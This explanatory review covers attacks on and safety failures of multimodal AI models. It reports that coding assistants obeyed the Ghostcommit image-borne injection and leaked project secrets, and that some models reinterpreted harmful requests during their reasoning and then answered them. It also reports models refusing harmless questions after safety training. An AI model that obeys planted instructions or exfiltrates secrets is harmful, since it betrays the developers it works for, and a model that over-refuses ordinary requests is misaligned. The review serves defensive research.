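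This attack resembles the label on the apple more than a command. The caption looked like the output of another device, and the model often relied on it over the visible scene, though nothing told it to ignore the blood. Operating-room screens display text that a model should take into account, so training the model to follow only the surgeon's instructions would not be enough. It would also have to check the text against the rest of the scene.

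Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by asking the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. The planted text made these intermediate judgments worse as well, especially those about flow and amount. The researchers conclude that the text disrupts perception and does not merely override the final decision. But the models might also have generated intermediate judgments to match the caption, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which happened.

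Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. Under attack, accuracy on the bleeding clips rose from 42 to 67 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, fell from 50 to 37 for o4-mini-high and stayed at 77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Passwords copied from a software project

A coding assistant can do more damage than a model that only describes pictures, because it reads and writes files. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes Ghostcommit, an attack on coding assistants that Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed on July 11, 2026. The attack planted an instruction in a PNG image.

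The attack starts with a pull request, a proposal to change a shared software project, which adds the picture and project rules that direct AI assistants to it. After the project accepts the change, nothing happens until a developer asks an assistant to write a routine piece of code. The assistant then reads the rules, opens the picture and follows the instruction in it, copying the project's passwords and access keys into the new code in a disguised form. If the developer publishes that code, the attacker can recover the passwords and keys.

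Antipov (2026) reports in *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab, that the assistants Cursor and Antigravity leaked secrets when running Claude Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.5. In one trial with Cursor and Sonnet, the copied data matched the original file exactly. Anthropic's assistant, Claude Code, refused with every model the researchers tried. In one case, an Opus model copied the secrets, then detected the deception and deleted them.

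So Sonnet leaked the secrets in two assistants and refused in a third. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) attributes the difference to the harness, the software around the model that controls which files it loads, which rules it treats as trusted and what it may do. The comparison supports this explanation because the model was the same in all three assistants, but it does not show which part of the harness was responsible. A demonstration of this kind also does not provide a success rate.

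Claude Code's refusal also doesn't show that it is generally immune. When it ran Sonnet, it objected that sending out secrets was inappropriate, so it identified a harmful act but may not have identified the instruction as coming from an outsider. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a few weeks earlier, Mozilla's 0DIN researchers had shown that instructions in seemingly clean code repositories could get Claude Code to run malicious commands and give an attacker remote access to the developer's machine. The ASSET attack was an obvious attempt at theft, which is probably easier to refuse than a command that looks like routine setup.

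In Ghostcommit, the picture served mainly to get past the people and programs that check proposed changes. "Nobody looks at images," the researchers wrote in their disclosure, which NSFOCUS quotes. Two automated reviewers, CodeRabbit and Bugbot, missed the problem, and CodeRabbit skips images by default. The attack works because the assistant reads text that the reviewers do not, so it does not require a model to trust pictured text more than typed text.

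Typed text can also create that difference. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* describes text on GitHub that the website does not display to people but that most agents receive. The ASSET researchers examined 6,480 pull requests in 300 active public projects and found that 73 per cent of the accepted ones had gone through without substantive review by a person or a program, so even a visible instruction might have gone unnoticed in those projects.

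Chattopadhyay and Ediga notified the makers of the affected tools before publishing. They also built a reviewer that examines both images and code. Antipov reports that in a test on 80 new pull requests, the reviewer missed one attack but caught every attack that used a picture, and it raised no false alarms on 30 harmless changes.

### How OWASP ranks the risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. It released the third version on August 4, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, as they had in both earlier versions, despite relatively few recorded incidents.

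The OWASP list has no separate entry for pictures. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for security testers, says the prompt injection entry covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. It lists an image as one possible source, along with a wiki page, the title of a bug report and a line in the model's long-term memory. Grouping images with text makes sense given the surgical results, in which typed and pictured text did similar damage. But it does not address the practical problem in Ghostcommit, where the reviewing tools handled the two differently.

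SC Media reports that the next two risks on the list are disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs. Ghostcommit involved all three risks. The assistant followed a stranger's instruction and exposed passwords, which it could do because it had access to a file it did not need for the task.

The ranking reflects practitioners' judgment, not a count of attacks. The security company Invicti argues that the low number of incidents means "the defenses are working", but it also describes injection through images, audio and video as "mostly undefended". If that is right, defences can't explain why attacks through pictures are scarce. Attackers may have had easier methods, or victims may not have noticed. For example, a developer whose assistant had copied passwords in disguised form into working code would see only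 the function they had asked for.

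## How training on images weakens refusals

The third risk in Liu and colleagues' 2024 survey is that training a chatbot on images weakens its refusals before any attacker is involved. If they are right, the image-trained chatbot should also refuse fewer harmful requests typed without a picture. Researchers can test this by giving the same requests to the original chatbot and to its image-trained version.

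Visual instruction tuning adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss over its training examples:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid v_i, q_i; \theta)$$

Here $v_i$ is an image, $q_i$ is a question about it, and $a_i$ is the answer the model should learn to give. The same weights produce these answers and the model's refusals, but the loss contains no term for harmful requests unless some of the examples are harmful requests. A change to the weights that improves the answers about images therefore lowers the loss even if it also weakens refusals.

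That explains why refusals are unprotected, but not why they should get worse. Researchers have proposed three causes:

- **Forgetting.** Networks tend to lose skills that further training does not exercise. In that case refusals should weaken even if the training data is harmless, and other unpractised skills may suffer too.
- **Harmful items in the data.** Some of the examples may show the model giving harmful answers. Removing them should then prevent the loss.
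- **A habit of answering.** Nearly every example shows a question followed by a helpful answer, so the model may learn to answer whatever it is asked. It should then also accept more harmless questions that it used to refuse by mistake, such as how to kill a Python process.

These can all happen at once. The first and third are hard to tell apart because a model that has lost the ability to refuse will also stop refusing harmless questions.

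### Typed requests before and after image training

Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, gave 100 harmful requests to four language models and to the versions of them inside LLaVA. They used no pictures in this test, so the differences come from the changed weights. They also ran the text attack of Zou and colleagues separately against each model. GPT-3.5 judged the answers. The success rates, in per cent, were:

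| Language model | Plain request, original | Plain request, LLaVA | Text attack, original | Text attack, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v0-7B | 2 | 20 | 95 | 98 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | 2 | 6 | 98 | 98 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-13B | 1 | 1 | 94 | 97 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0 | 0 | 23 | 86 |

On average, image training raised the success rate by 5.5 percentage points for plain requests and by 17.3 points for the text attack. Most of the rise for plain requests came from the oldest Vicuna, and most of the rise for the attack came from Llama-2. The attack already worked on the Vicuna models at least 94 per cent of the time, so their rate had little room to rise.

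Llama-2 and LLaVA, its image-trained version, both refused all 100 plain requests, so a simple safety test would have found no damage. But LLaVA's refusals were much easier to break with attack texts. Texts computed on Llama-2 worked on LLaVA in 21 per cent of cases, while texts computed on LLaVA defeated LLaVA but never worked on Llama-2.

In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to two models outside the LLaVA family, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2. They asked 40 questions on prohibited subjects, with and without known jailbreak texts, and labelled all 1,800 answers by hand. Each of the three image-trained models gave harmful answers more often than the language model it came from. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 6 percentage points higher than Vicuna's without a jailbreak text and 27.5 points higher with one.

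The image-trained models in this study always received a picture, sometimes a blank one, so part of the difference could come from the presence of an image. With a jailbreak text, a blank picture led to more harmful answers than a relevant one. Pantazopoulos and colleagues consider forgetting the most plausible cause but did not test it against the alternatives.

### Ordinary text does similar damage

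In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on three widely used sets of helpful answers. One was LLaVA's visual instruction data, for which they connected the model to CLIP's vision encoder. The other two, Alpaca and Dolly, contain only text.

The researchers then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. After one pass through LLaVA's data, the share of harmful answers rose from 0 to 18.8 per cent. It rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent with Alpaca and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent with Dolly.

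So the survey's claim is correct for this model, but images may not be the main cause. Most of the damage also occurred when the training data had no images, which suggests that it comes from further training on helpful answers, with or without images. The results don't show whether image data is somewhat worse than text, because the three datasets differ in size and content, and Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt with each.

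The same thing happened to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that OpenAI let customers train on their own data. After training on Alpaca, its share of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. With 250 examples of refusals added to the Alpaca data, the share was 21.8 per cent, and with 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent. Training on refusals therefore helped, as the forgetting explanation predicts, but adding more of them did not restore the original level. Qi and colleagues point out that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make the model safe, whereas their own training only gave it examples to imitate.

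On both models, refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the others, so an average over all categories can hide a much larger loss in some of them. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly.

### Harmful items in LLaVA's data

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) examined the training data. Other language models had written much of it, and nobody had made sure it was all harmless. Llama-Guard, a classifier that detects harmful content, flagged 247 items in the data for LLaVA-1.5, including sexual material, insults to religions, references to drug abuse and jailbreak texts. It probably missed others.

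The researchers removed the flagged items and trained LLaVA-1.5 again. They tested each version without images on three sets of typed requests: about 500 harmful instructions, the same instructions with a short addition designed to weaken refusals, and 200 harmful questions from XSTest. XSTest also contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table shows the percentage of each set that the models did not refuse:

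| Model | Harmful instructions | With the addition | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 5.8 | 73.3 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 0.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1 | 74.2 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned data | 1.7 | 63.5 | 6.5 | 83.2 |

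The harmful items explain only part of the rise, since the models trained on cleaned data were still less safe than Vicuna. Cleaning undid about a fifth of the rise on plain harmful instructions and about half of it on instructions with the addition. On XSTest's harmful questions, it undid a quarter of the rise for the smaller model and more than three-quarters for the larger one, although the larger model's rise was only nine questions.

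Harmful items in the training data weakened refusals more when the researchers trained the model with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights in place and training a small set of additional ones. The LoRA versions trained on uncleaned data refused less often than the fully trained ones on all three harmful sets, but the two methods gave similar results with cleaned data. Zong and colleagues think LoRA learns more readily from a few examples and so picks up more from the harmful ones.

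The last column supports the third explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B's acceptance rate was 17.2 points higher than Vicuna's on harmless questions and 17.0 points higher on harmful ones, so it seems to have become more willing to answer in general. The increases were less even in the larger model, at 10.0 points on harmless questions and 4.5 points on harmful ones.

Like Niu and colleagues, the researchers counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as acceptance, so they repeated the evaluation with Llama-Guard as the judge.

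MiniGPT-v2's developers trained its language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, using LoRA, whereas the language model in its predecessor, MiniGPT-4, stayed frozen. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every plain harmful instruction in this test, but MiniGPT-v2 failed to refuse 19.0 per cent of them.

### Training on filtered data

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the harmful-data explanation more strictly in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They removed every example from LLaVA's data whose text Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe or whose image an image classifier flagged, then trained Llama-2-Chat 7B on the rest.

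The success rate of typed attacks rose from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent. Most of the increase came from WildJailbreak, a test whose requests are worded to get around refusals, where the rate rose from 10.9 to 58.1 per cent. On SorryBench, the other typed test, it rose from 6.5 to 26.2 per cent. As with the Llama-2 pair in the study by Tu and colleagues, refusals weakened most when someone was trying to break them.

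Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both to filter harmful content out of the training data and to judge the model's answers. One advantage of using the same classifier for both is that the model can't simply have copied the answers judged harmful from training examples that the classifier could detect, because those had already been removed.

The experiment shows that a large loss of safety can occur without harmful items in the training data. It doesn't show how much those items would have added, because Lee and colleagues did not train a matching model on unfiltered data. Their paper also reports a rise from 11.6 to 58.7 per cent for a model built on Vicuna, but that model's results are identical in every column to those for the public LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two may be the same model, in which case the result is not evidence about filtering.

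General forgetting doesn't explain these results well either. Lee and colleagues tested knowledge, common sense, mathematics and several languages, and the average score was 51.4 per cent both before and after image training. Zong and colleagues found that the fully trained LLaVA-1.5 models scored about five to seven points lower on a combined measure of knowledge and answer quality. But that decline is small compared with a fivefold increase in successful attacks, so refusals seem more fragile than most of what the model has learned.

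A habit of answering could explain the difference, because it would directly reduce refusals without affecting arithmetic. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model refused fell from 68.0 to 19.6 per cent. Zong and colleagues found Llama-2-7B-Chat much less cautious, accepting 68.4 per cent of those questions, so the starting level depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on harmless examples in which it often declines to answer for innocent reasons, such as a picture too blurred to read. If the model still refused harmful requests afterwards, the habit of answering would be the main cause.

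### Layers that matter for refusals

To find where in the network the damage occurs, Lee and colleagues also compared the vectors that harmful questions produced at each layer of the original model and the image-trained one. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest ones. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2-Chat as especially important for recognising and refusing harmful requests.

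To test which layers mattered, the researchers repeated the training with different groups of layers frozen. With none frozen, typed attacks succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time. Freezing layers 6 to 14 reduced this to 41.3 per cent. Freezing the first six layers raised it slightly, as did freezing all those after layer 14, even though the deepest layers had changed most. The model did equally well on image tasks whether or not layers 6 to 14 were frozen.

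This is better evidence than the similarity scores because it comes from an experiment that changed the training. But freezing the layers prevented only about a third of the loss, so changes elsewhere must also affect refusals, perhaps by altering what reaches those layers or how later layers use their output. Attacks with images still succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent without freezing. Preserving refusals of typed requests did little to extend them to requests made with pictures, which the original model had never learned to refuse.

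Lee and colleagues show that filtering the data is not enough to prevent image training from weakening refusals. They also call this weakening inevitable, which is too strong a conclusion from one training recipe applied to two similar language models, especially since their own freezing experiment reduced it.

### When safety training comes last

Pantazopoulos and colleagues recommended including safety in every stage of training, or at least in the last one. Lee and colleagues tested how much the order matters. They used VLGuard, the set of safety examples with images that Zong and colleagues had created, in two ways: mixed into the visual instruction data, or as a separate stage afterward. The results, in per cent, were:

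| Version of Llama-2-Chat 7B | Typed attacks succeeding | Image attacks succeeding | Harmless questions refused | Score on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4 | – | 68.0 | – |
| Image training only | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Safety examples last | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |

Mixing in the safety examples nearly eliminated successful image attacks but hardly restored refusals of typed requests. As with typographic images, the training seems to have produced refusals mainly for requests in a form similar to the examples. Although the average success rate of image attacks was low, the model trained on the mixture still failed 39.5 per cent of the time on SIUO, a test that requires a model to work out the danger from the image and the text together.

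Putting the safety examples last made the model refuse both typed and image attacks almost every time, so the weakening of refusals can be reversed. However, the model also refused 73.2 per cent of harmless questions. The original had already refused 68.0 per cent, but the same procedure raised the Vicuna version's rate from 25.3 to 92.8 per cent. Some of these refusals were clearly automatic. For example, the model refused a typed question with no picture because, it said, the image was unsafe.

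Almost all of the fall in the score on image tasks comes from one of three tests, MME, where the model dropped from 61.2 to 2.0 per cent. On the other two it lost 5.2 and 2.8 points. MME questions have two possible answers, and a collapse on this test alone may mean that the model stopped answering in the expected form rather than that it lost the ability to understand pictures.

Training with human preferences was less drastic. Lee and colleagues added it after the image training on Tulu-2, a language model with no earlier preference training. Text-only preference data lowered the success rate of typed attacks from 64.7 to 40.9 per cent, but image attacks still succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time. When the preference data included images, typed attacks succeeded 19.5 per cent of the time and image attacks 14.0 per cent. Safety training therefore has to include images as well as come last.

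These experiments began with chatbots that had already been through safety training. In models such as Kimi K2.5, image training began before safety training was finished, but it could still make the later safety training less effective. Testing this would require two models with the same text data and safety training, only one of which had been trained on images.

Results from fully trained current models are weaker but still relevant evidence. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that three recent Gemini models gave harmful answers at average rates between 2.3 and 4.3 per cent without attacks. With jailbreaks, the rate was 1.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 33.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model trained on images from the start can therefore have robust refusals, though it doesn't always. The large Qwen3-VL models also refused nearly all typed requests in the tests of typographic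 images. These results don't show whether the same models would have refused more reliably without training on images.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL refuse less often when a user asks them to locate something in an image than when the user asks for an answer in words. Further safety training improved refusals for both kinds of task. The difference looks more like a gap in what the final safety training covers than damage from image training, because a model that had lost its refusals would probably also fail to refuse when answering in words.

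### Training a finished model to reason

A model can be trained further after its safety training. Since 2024, developers have trained many multimodal models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such models with the multimodal models they were built from. On three jailbreak tests, the average attack success rate was 11.5 percentage points higher after the reasoning training.

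The size of the change varied widely. Three of the seven reasoning models started from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion parameters. Their average rise over the three tests was 9 points for LlamaV-o1, 15 for Mulberry-Llama and 30 for LLaVA-CoT. MM-Eureka, which started from InternVL-2.5-8B, did not get worse on average. Since models with the same starting point differed this much, the size of the loss of safety must depend on how developers train the model and on the data they use.

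This study examines models that could already process images before developers added reasoning, though it is sometimes grouped with studies of image training. It extends to multimodal models the finding of Qi and colleagues that training unrelated to safety can weaken refusals, whatever skill it teaches.

Lou and colleagues also found cases in which a model noticed that a request was harmful, then reinterpreted it as educational or humorous during its reasoning and answered it. Long reasoning sometimes improved safety, but not reliably. Kimi-VL-Thinking scored 10.9 points higher than its base model on SIUO, a test in which the danger is not obvious from either the picture or the text alone, while R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT scored more than 10 points lower than theirs.

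Lou and colleagues found an exception to the usual pattern of stronger refusals for text than for images. When they replaced the images in their tests with written captions, most models became safer, but Llama 3.2 Vision became less safe. The success rate of attacks on it rose from 38.5 to 58.5 per cent on *MM-SafetyBench* and from 5.7 to 44.3 per cent on the JailBreaKV jailbreak test. Its refusals apparently depended partly on the presence of a picture. However, another model wrote the captions, which may have described some of the content more clearly than Llama could read it from the images.

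### Deliberately harmful training data

Ordinary image training neither rewards nor penalises harmful answers, whereas training on deliberately harmful examples directly makes them more probable. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the entire LLaVA instruction set, the rate of harmful answers rose to 18.8 per cent. Training it instead on 100 explicitly harmful examples raised the rate to 80.0 per cent.

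Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, used LoRA to train Gemma3-4B, a small multimodal model from Google, on photographs of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated subjects to see whether the harmful behavior had spread. Other researchers had already observed such spread in text-only models and named it emergent misalignment.

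Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The mean score was 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on typed questions. Before this training, the model scored 1.4 on the questions with images, so the training clearly affected much more than its answers about faces.

Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests may underestimate the damage to multimodal models. This is plausible because all the harmful training examples contained an image, so another input with an image may be more likely to trigger what the model learned from them. However, the 150 typed questions and the 250 questions with images were not versions of the same questions, so some of the gap may come from their content.

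The paper also reports that a training set with only 10 per cent harmful examples produced a score of 39.1, more than half the score for entirely harmful data. This figure needs checking, because the paper gives the same score, 39.12 with a margin of 1.51, for a different run that used entirely harmful data and the smallest LoRA setting. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. Even if the figure is right, 10 per cent is a far larger share than the few hundred flagged items make up in LLaVA's data, so the result doesn't show that those items did comparable damage.

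Careful screening of the training data can remove much of what makes deliberately harmful training work. It does much less for ordinary image data, where Lee and colleagues found a large loss of safety even after the harmful examples were removed. A developer using ordinary image data therefore has to test the model's refusals again after training, and the results for Llama-2 show that the test must include attacks as well as plain requests.

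## How an image can weaken refusal when the language model is unchanged

An image can weaken refusal even when the language model's weights have not changed. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use a frozen copy of Vicuna, so without an image, as Qi and colleagues point out, they are identical to the text-only chatbot. If such a model refuses a request sent without a picture but answers it when a picture is attached, the cause must be the vectors that the picture added to the input, because the same language model produced both replies.

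The conclusion is less clear for LLaVA. Its weights are also the same with and without a picture, but unlike those of a frozen language model, they were changed by image training. That training may have made LLaVA answer more readily whenever visual vectors are present.

The frozen models had one newly trained part, the connector. Zhu and colleagues describe the output of MiniGPT-4's connector as a "soft prompt", a set of vectors that influences the language model much as a typed instruction would. They trained the connector only to make Vicuna describe images, so its vectors may push the model towards answering as well as convey the content of the picture. This effect is inferred from the training method and was not measured.

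### Hidden states and a threshold for refusal

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, often 32 in a model with seven billion parameters. Each layer updates a vector, called a hidden state, for every position in the input. The model chooses the first word of its response from the hidden state at the last position, so this state must contain the information that determines whether the model begins with a refusal or an answer.

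To find a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, researchers average the hidden states for each kind and subtract:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The further a hidden state lies along $d$, the more the request resembles the harmful ones. Suppose that a model refuses whenever this position is above 3. The following sketch uses invented numbers and reduces thousands of dimensions to two:

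| Input | Position along $d$ | Position in another direction | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Harmless request | 1 | 1 | No |
| Harmful request with an image | 2 | 5 | No |
| Harmless request with an image | −2 | 5 | No |

The image moved both requests three units towards the harmless side, and the harmful one is now below the threshold. The two requests are still four units apart. Adding 3 to the first number whenever there is an image would make the model refuse the harmful request again, without making it refuse the harmless one.

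An image could also erase most of the information about harm, rather than displace it as in the first case. Suppose that harmful requests with an image averaged 2 and harmless ones 1.5, with individual requests scattered a unit or more around those averages. No fixed correction would separate the two groups, because one large enough to restore the refusals would also make the model refuse harmless requests. Studies of hidden states have found signs of both displacement and erasure.

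### A harmless photograph next to a harmful request

The best evidence for displacement comes from requests whose harmful content is entirely in the typed text. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, which appeared in the Findings of the ACL conference in 2025, used 1,110 such requests. Each came with a harmless photograph that the model didn't need in order to answer. The researchers also tried blank images, and then a correction to the hidden states. The table shows the percentage of answers judged unsafe for two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and for ShareGPT4V, another open model built on Vicuna:

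| Model | Text only | With photograph | With blank image | With photograph, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 61.53 | 56.87 | 3.15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68 | 31.80 | 38.51 | 0.79 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13 | 57.09 | 52.36 | 1.46 |

The photograph contained no hazard for the models to overlook. Blank images had about as much effect as photographs, so the effect came mainly from the presence of an image.

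Liu, Shang and colleagues propose that an image moves the hidden states away from the region where the language model learned to refuse. They plotted the states and found that inputs with and without images formed separate groups. This separation is weak evidence on its own, because any model that uses images has to represent whether it has received one.

The correction is a better test. For each request, the researchers measured how the hidden states changed when they attached a meaningless image, then removed that change from the states produced with the real photograph:

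$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h_{\text{photo}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{meaningless}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the correction undoes the average effect of having an image while keeping what is specific to the photograph. Much larger values of $\alpha$ made the models malfunction. The correction worked best when applied to all 32 layers. In one comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, correcting every layer left 4.32 per cent of answers unsafe, while correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.94 per cent.

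The researchers also tried correcting all requests with a single direction instead of computing a separate correction for each. A direction computed from the 1,110 requests reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate from 21.52 to 6.06 per cent on a separate set of 330 jailbreak texts paired with photographs. For a fixed correction to carry over like this, images must have moved the states in a similar way across different requests.

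However, the correction seems to do more than undo the effect of the image. On the jailbreak texts, it reduced ShareGPT4V's rate of unsafe answers from 19.32 to 1.14 per cent, well below the 10.23 per cent for the same texts without an image. The correction probably also made the model more reluctant to answer in general. The researchers found little change in its performance on science questions and picture descriptions, but they did not test it on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

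The effect of the image itself may also be smaller than the table suggests. In *MM-SafetyBench*, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to only about 5 per cent of questions on illegal activity paired with an unrelated picture. Liu, Shang and colleagues used a language model as judge and counted only refusals as safe, so a reply that ignored the request and described the photograph could have counted as unsafe.

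### Harmful content in the picture

When the harmful content is in the picture, the model has to extract it before it can refuse. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 images showing pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns or knives. A model wrote a caption for each. The researchers then asked three multimodal models to describe the harmful content, giving them either the image or its caption, and gave the captions to the original language models too. The table shows the lowest and highest refusal rates across the seven subjects, in per cent:

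| Multimodal model | Original language model, caption | Multimodal model, caption | Multimodal model, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 12.3–52.5 | 11.7–51.9 | 0.2–2.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5–39.5 | 7.1–39.3 | 0.0–1.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 35.6–89.0 | 33.9–88.7 | 1.5–5.7 |

InstructBLIP is the most informative of the three because its language model was frozen. Its refusal rates for captions were within three points of Vicuna's on every subject, and the small differences presumably come from the test procedure. It almost never refused images. Refusing isn't always right, since describing a photograph of a knife or a glass of beer does no harm, but the models refused many captions with the same content, and that difference still needs an explanation.

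Xu and colleagues looked for the layers in which a refusal begins. They converted the hidden state after each layer into probabilities for the next word, then found the first layer where an apologetic word such as "sorry" gained more probability than any other word. To make refusals easy to detect, they had instructed the models to apologise if the input was harmful, so the result partly shows where the models follow that instruction. Attention to the harmful words peaked in the same layers, and blocking that attention there reduced refusals more than blocking it in other layers.

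In those layers, the hidden states for an image and its caption were not very similar. To test whether this mattered, the researchers added the caption's average hidden state to the image's hidden states. The models then refused harmful images more often, especially when the researchers did this in the layers they had identified. The language model could therefore still refuse when it received the information in the form that text produces. But the caption's state also supplies information about the harm, so the experiment doesn't show that the image's own states contained that information.

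A training experiment avoids part of this problem. Xu and colleagues trained a new model on LLaVA's data with an extra loss that rewarded similar hidden states for an image and its caption. The data included no examples of refusing harmful images. The new model refused between 9.5 and 30.8 per cent of harmful images, depending on the subject. These rates were between about half and three-quarters of those at which its language model refused the captions. However, each image came with a related text retrieved from a database that contained 5,000 harmful texts. Some refusals may have been responses to that text, although the researchers report that, even without it, the model did better than LLaVA-1.5.

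Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, tested whether the information about harm was still present. They paired harmful and harmless requests with related images, then made a text version of each pair by replacing the image with a caption. They trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful inputs from the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. A classifier trained on the text versions was right about 90 per cent of the time on new text versions. On inputs with images, it was right about 60 per cent of the time and labelled about 70 per cent of the harmful inputs harmless.

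The researchers conclude that images shift the hidden states towards the harmless side, but a shift alone doesn't explain their results. A classifier trained on inputs with images could learn a shifted boundary and do about as well as the one for text, yet it reached only about 65 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Most of what a simple classifier could use in the text versions was therefore missing or in a more complicated form, which is closer to the second case in the sketch. *FigStep* had found a similar overlap for text shown as an image.

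Zou, Kang and colleagues also developed a correction. The model first writes a caption for the image, and the researchers run the request a second time with the caption in place of the image. They then adjust the hidden state from the first run:

$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h_{\text{image}} - \frac{(h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{caption}})\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

Multiplying both sides by $d$ gives $h_{\text{corrected}}\cdot d = h_{\text{caption}}\cdot d$, so the correction replaces the image's position along the harm direction with the caption's and leaves everything else unchanged. On pictures of written phrases from *MM-SafetyBench*, it reduced the attack success rate from 72.0 to 43.3 per cent for MiniGPT-4 and from 69.3 to 39.7 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

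This is good evidence that position along $d$ affects refusals. It also shows that the models could often describe the image well enough for the language model to recognise the harm. But the judgment came from the run with the caption, so the correction doesn't show that the model had made the same judgment from the image and then failed to act on it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) says corrections of this general type are still limited for multimodal models, and proposes changing selected activations for both text and images.

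A shift towards the harmless side doesn't always lead to more harmful answers. When the images were computer-generated pictures of objects or activities instead of written phrases, attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 52.7 per cent for typed requests.

### Hazards that a model sees but does not judge unsafe

A model may answer a harmful request that includes an image because it fails to recognise the hazard, or because it recognises the hazard and answers anyway. If it fails to recognise the hazard, its hidden states should contain little sign of harm, and supplying the missing information should restore the refusal. If it recognises the hazard and answers anyway, a classifier should still be able to detect the harm in the hidden states.

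To recognise a hazard, a model must see what is in the picture and judge that it makes the request dangerous. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, offer some evidence that models can do the first. They took the vectors that LLaVA's connector produced for a picture of harmful text and looked up the most similar word vectors in the language model's vocabulary. The matches included "method", "illegal" and "organ", although LLaVA could not transcribe the text correctly when asked. The example is only an illustration, but it suggests that some of the meaning reached the language model.

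Models that read the text accurately did not always refuse. Qwen2.5-VL read such pictures correctly but fully complied with 60 per cent of the *FigStep* requests in the study by Ren and colleagues, while LLaVA fully complied with 48 per cent.

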